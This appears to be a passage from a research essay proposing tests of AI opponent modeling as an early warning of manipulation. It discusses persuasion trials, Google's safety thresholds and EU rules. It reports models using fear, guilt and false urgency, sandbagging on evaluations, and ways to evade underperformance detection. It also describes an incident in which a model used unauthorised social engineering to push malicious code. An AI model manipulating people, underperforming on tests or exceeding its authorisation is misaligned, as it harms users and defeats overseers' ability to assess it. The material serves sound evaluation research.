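To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The share of people who switched sides differed by only about 3 percentage points between the two conditions, which could have been chance. This is the main evidence that models that use manipulative tactics more often do not consistently influence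 people more.

Explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering in only 3 of 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health, and the researchers did not count tactics in finance or health. Results for individual tactics were also mixed. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. But the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

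The outcomes also include honest persuasion, so someone who switched funds after hearing a good argument counts the same as someone who switched out of fear. The researchers did not measure how well Gemini understood each participant, so the results can't show whether it adapted to people or gave everyone much the same arguments.

A smaller experiment with 233 people came closer to separating manipulation from good advice. Participants discussed hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with one of three AI agents and then rated their options. One agent tried to help, one had a hidden incentive to promote a worse option, and one had the same kind of incentive plus established psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, the odds that people rated the promoted option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the agent that had only the incentive as with the helpful agent, and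 8.0 times as high with the agent that also had the tactics. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 5.5 and 5.7.

Coaching may have helped in the financial decisions, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it helped overall. With fewer than 80 people per agent, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A list of tactics also doesn't include a model of the person, so an agent that knows how to create false urgency still has to work out whether a particular purchasing manager would hurry or become suspicious.

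### Thresholds for developers and regulators

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as a severe misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each risk, Google defines a critical capability level, the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm without safeguards. Google introduced the level for manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as exploratory.

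Google runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model, and sets alert thresholds meant to give notice before a model reaches a critical level. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, which can be new safeguards or, if the critical level still looks distant, a higher alert threshold. The April 2026 version of Google's framework added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some risks, but not for manipulation.

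The chapter on harmful manipulation in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat models, methods for drawing out the model's full ability, and independent external testing. Unlike the chapter on chemical and biological risks, it has no section on whether the model recognized tests or deliberately underperformed, although that problem matters at least as much for manipulation.

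Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Tests before release cannot ethically cause significant harm, so they have to rely on milder outcomes.

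Opponent modeling scores would fit Google's alert thresholds fairly well, because those thresholds can draw on many kinds of evidence. Under the EU's approach, a high score would not count as manipulation, but it could help a developer judge whether significant harm was likely.

### Why add another test?

Randomized trials with people are the best way to measure influence. Gausen points out that an automated test can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but their effect depends on who reads them and what that person already believes. However, trials with people are slow and expensive. AISI has run dozens of studies of AI influence over two years, with more than 80,000 participants.

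Replacing participants with simulated people can distort the results. When Akbulut and colleagues did this, the share of Gemini's replies that used manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. This is probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation than real participants do.

A cheap test of opponent modeling could help a developer decide which models need a full trial. It could also help explain a trial's results, such as by showing whether a persuasive model is good at modeling people or just produces many arguments. The research so far suggests four such tests, all of which exist in some form.

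| Test | What researchers have run | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation gain against people | Simple programs playing students at rock-paper-scissors | Language models playing people, with and without a record of past moves |
| Target's mind hidden or revealed | MindGames, with o3 and earlier models | Current models, using the kind of information a company would hold |
| Wrong person's profile | A simulated swap between a model of humans and a model of Q-learning | Swapping the profiles of two real people |
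| Prediction compared with steering | Comparisons of a few models of people, in separate tasks | Both measurements for the same system and the same people |

### Playing people for points

Evaluators could have a language model play a simple repeated game against people and measure its exploitation gain, which in rock-paper-scissors is its average score per round. Brockbank and Vul's most successful program gained about 0.17 points a round against students, which is a useful baseline for language models.

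The test would need little data. The standard deviation of a single round is about 0.8 points, so around 2,100 rounds would usually be enough to detect an average gain of 0.05 points. Seven people could play that many if each played one match of 300 rounds, although a sample that represented people in general would have to be much larger.

Evaluators could hide the record of earlier rounds in half of the matches. If the gain disappears in those matches, the model was getting it from the opponent's history. Evaluators would also need to decide whether the model may run code, because it could then write a short program that counts the opponent's habits, much like the programs the students faced. A test without code would measure how well the model spots patterns unaided. Real agents can often run code, so it makes sense to report both results.

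This test is the furthest from manipulation because spotting habits involves no influence. It would come closer if the model could send the other player a message before each throw, such as "I'm going to throw rock." A person who believes it will throw paper, and a model that expects this can throw scissors. The difference between the model's winnings with and without messages would measure what it gains by influencing people. The players would have agreed to a game in which bluffing is allowed, so the test would raise few ethical problems.

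### Hiding and revealing the target's mind

Evaluators could run a persuasion task twice, once with the person's beliefs and desires hidden and once with them revealed, as in MindGames.

Evaluations should report both success rates, not only the difference between them. Suppose system A succeeds 10% of the time when the person's mind is hidden and 12% when it is revealed, while system B succeeds 60% of the time when it is hidden and 62% when it is revealed. Both gain 2 percentage points, but system A can't plan even with the information, and system B barely needs it.

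A large difference suggests that a model could be more manipulative in deployment than in testing. A model like o3, which beat the MindGames program only when it could see the program's beliefs and desires, may look harmless in a test that gives it no information about its target. A company could make the same model much more effective by connecting it to a customer database. Google's framework calls for testing models with the kinds of tools and extra computation that real systems are likely to have. In tests of manipulation, these should include files of personal information about the target.

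A new version of MindGames could give the model a realistic file on a purchasing manager, with two years of orders, a few emails and a note about a factory shutdown, and let it work out which details are relevant.

### Giving the system the wrong person's profile

A profile can make a system more persuasive without giving it useful information about the individual. For example, it might lead the system to write longer and more concrete messages. To check for this, researchers could secretly give the system one person's profile while it talks to another. The numbers below are invented.

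| Profile | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Another person's | 41% |
| The right person's | 45% |

Of the 10 percentage points that the right profile adds compared with no profile, 6 come from having any profile and only 4 from having the right one.

The group without a profile is essential because the wrong profile could make the system less persuasive than no profile at all. The system might answer objections the person doesn't have, as one version of the ToMAP persuader seemed to do. Comparing only right and wrong profiles would then exaggerate the value of the right one.

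Researchers could also swap in the profile of someone of the same age, sex, job and political party. If success barely falls, the system was probably relying on stereotypes, but if it falls a lot, the system was using something more individual. In long conversations, researchers could also measure whether the system detects that the profile doesn't fit, which a system that models people well should do after a few replies.

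The main drawback is the number of participants required. Reliably detecting the 4-point difference in the example would take about 2,400 people in each group, compared with about 370 for the 10-point difference. A swap test is therefore practical for only a few models at a time, unless the effects are large.

### Comparing prediction with steering

Evaluators could ask a system to forecast what people will do if left alone and how they would react to a message, and then measure whether the system can use those forecasts to influence people.

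Suppose a seller can send purchasing managers one of two honest messages, a written guarantee of the delivery date or a discount for large orders. Half of the managers care more about reliability and half about price. Each manager has a 50% chance of ordering after the message that suits them and a 30% chance after the other. Sending everyone the same message produces orders from 40% of managers, and matching every manager correctly produces orders from 50%. A system that identifies the right message 70% of the time gets

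0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%

The 4 extra percentage points are the conversational equivalent of an exploitation gain. A system might forecast this week's orders almost perfectly from past orders and still get only 40%, because it can't predict who would respond to what.

Researchers would first assign messages at random, so they could check how well the system forecasts people's reactions. They would then let the system choose messages for a new group. Every message could be true and useful, and the test wouldn't have to leave anyone worse off.

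If many systems turn out to steer people well without being able to forecast their choices, as RaCaS did, prediction tests are the wrong way to get early warning of manipulation.

### Do the scores predict manipulation?

Answering this question requires results from many models, outcomes measured on people and a control for general capability.

Suppose modeling scores correlate at 0.7 with success at manipulation across many models. That looks impressive, but suppose both also correlate at 0.8 with general capability. The partial correlation measures what is left after removing the part that general capability can explain:

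(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)] = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

General capability alone would account for 64% of the variation in manipulation success between models, and adding the opponent modeling score would raise this to 65%. An evaluator who already knew how capable a model was would learn almost nothing more about its manipulation success from an opponent modeling test.

The partial correlation is very sensitive to the correlations with general capability. If each of those were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.41. If each were 0.84, it would be almost 0. A slightly noisy test of general capability could lower true correlations of 0.84 to 0.8, and the noise would then account for the remaining 0.17. Controlling for a broad test that includes questions about people would also remove some of the skill the evaluator is trying to study, so a test of mathematics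 or programming would be a better control.

Measuring a partial correlation of 0.17 also takes many models. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.33 to 0.59 with 19 models and from about 0.03 to 0.30 with 192, assuming each model counts as independent evidence. Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks overlapped heavily, and three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models. The four tests of opponent modeling might overlap too, and a similar analysis could show whether they measure one skill or several. That study needed no human participants, but measuring manipulation by 192 models, at 500 people per model, would take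 96,000 participants, roughly as many as AISI has recruited in two years.

The 19 models come from the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested persuasion on more than 700 political issues, according to the AI Security Institute. Researchers could run opponent modeling tests on any of these models that are still available and compare the scores with the study's persuasion results. This would be an inexpensive start, but the study measured persuasion rather than manipulation, and the models are now old.

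An experiment may work better than collecting hundreds of models. Researchers could train two copies of one model and give only one of them practice at estimating what listeners think, as Han and colleagues did with ToMAP. Both copies would then talk to people. The copies would have nearly the same general capability, so a clear difference in success would be good evidence that modeling helps. Repeating this with a few different models would show whether the result generalizes.

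The choice of which outcome to measure also matters. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) tested another supposed precondition for harmful behavior, consistent preferences. In all five models, preferences predicted the advice the model gave about donations and which requests it refused, but did not consistently predict how well it performed tasks. Opponent modeling might similarly predict whether a system can get people to reveal secrets but not whether it can change their politics. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini's success in one domain poorly predicted its success in another, so a single modeling score is unlikely to predict success in every domain equally well.

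Finally, researchers should fit the relationship on older models and check whether it predicts how newer ones do with people.

### Reasons to distrust the scores

Skill in games may not carry over to conversations, which the proposed studies would test. Skill in laboratory conversations may also not carry over to ordinary life, which is a problem for every laboratory evaluation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's superhuman persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same systems. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks this is probably right, but also argues that AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics.

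Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Reaching an audience often costs more than writing the message, people have more to lose from changing their beliefs, and they hear competing views. The first reason concerns a manipulator's resources rather than its skill, and it doesn't apply when the person contacts the AI first. A model can also find its own audience. In an incident AISI describes from the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering, without authorization, to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A modeling score doesn't measure how often such opportunities will arise, so evaluators have to assess them separately.

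Persuasion can also succeed without opponent modeling, as AI systems that flood people with factual claims have shown, so a system that scores low on these tests could still be persuasive. The tests would still cover the danger that depends on understanding individuals.

A model might also recognize a test and underperform. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Opponent modeling makes this problem worse, because a model that is good at working out what people believe and want should also be good at working out what its evaluators are looking for.

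Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can partly guard against models that underperform on purpose. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model that misses easy questions but answers hard ones doesn't fit any level of ability, which makes its score suspect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the method can detect naive underperformance. But a more careful model could avoid detection by consistently imitating a weaker one, getting the easy questions right and missing the hard ones.

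Evaluators could also train a copy of the model on the task. In AISI's hidden-fact game, open-weight models given extra training scored far higher than every released model. If a little training raises a model's score a lot, the original score probably understated what the model could do. Low scores on direct manipulation tests may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Games have an advantage here, since a model that refuses to manipulate someone will usually agree to play rock-paper-scissors.

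The last objection is that the tests would flag good tutors, negotiators and customer service agents. Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation are likely to also limit useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. How serious this objection is depends on what happens after a high score.

Suppose 10 of 100 models would manipulate people effectively in a full trial, and a modeling test flags 9 of them along with 27 of the other 90. Only a quarter of the 36 flagged models are dangerous, so restricting all of them would restrict 27 models merely for having a useful skill. If the developer instead runs full trials on only the flagged models, it avoids 64 expensive trials but misses one dangerous model. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the missed model could do.

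### What a score would justify

A high score would justify a trial with people in the domains and countries where the developer plans to release the model. Location matters because Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or the US. Until the trial is finished, a developer could reasonably limit the model's access to personal files and its memory of past conversations. Calling the model manipulative would also require evidence of propensity, such as how often it misleads people when it has a hidden goal but no instructions to deceive.

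A low score on a test of opponent modeling could justify postponing a costly test of individually targeted manipulation, but only if evaluators had trained a copy of the model on the task and given that copy the tools and data the model would have in use. It would not justify skipping ordinary persuasion trials. If the model is otherwise very capable, evaluators should check for deliberate underperformance before accepting a low score.

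Mixed results could be the most useful. If a model fails when it has to find out what people think but succeeds when given their profiles, the developer should control access to profiles. If the wrong person's profile works as well as the right person's, restricting personal data will probably do little, and the developer would do better to check whether the model's claims are true. If a model predicts people accurately but can't steer them, the developer could allow it to make forecasts and retest it whenever training improves its planning.
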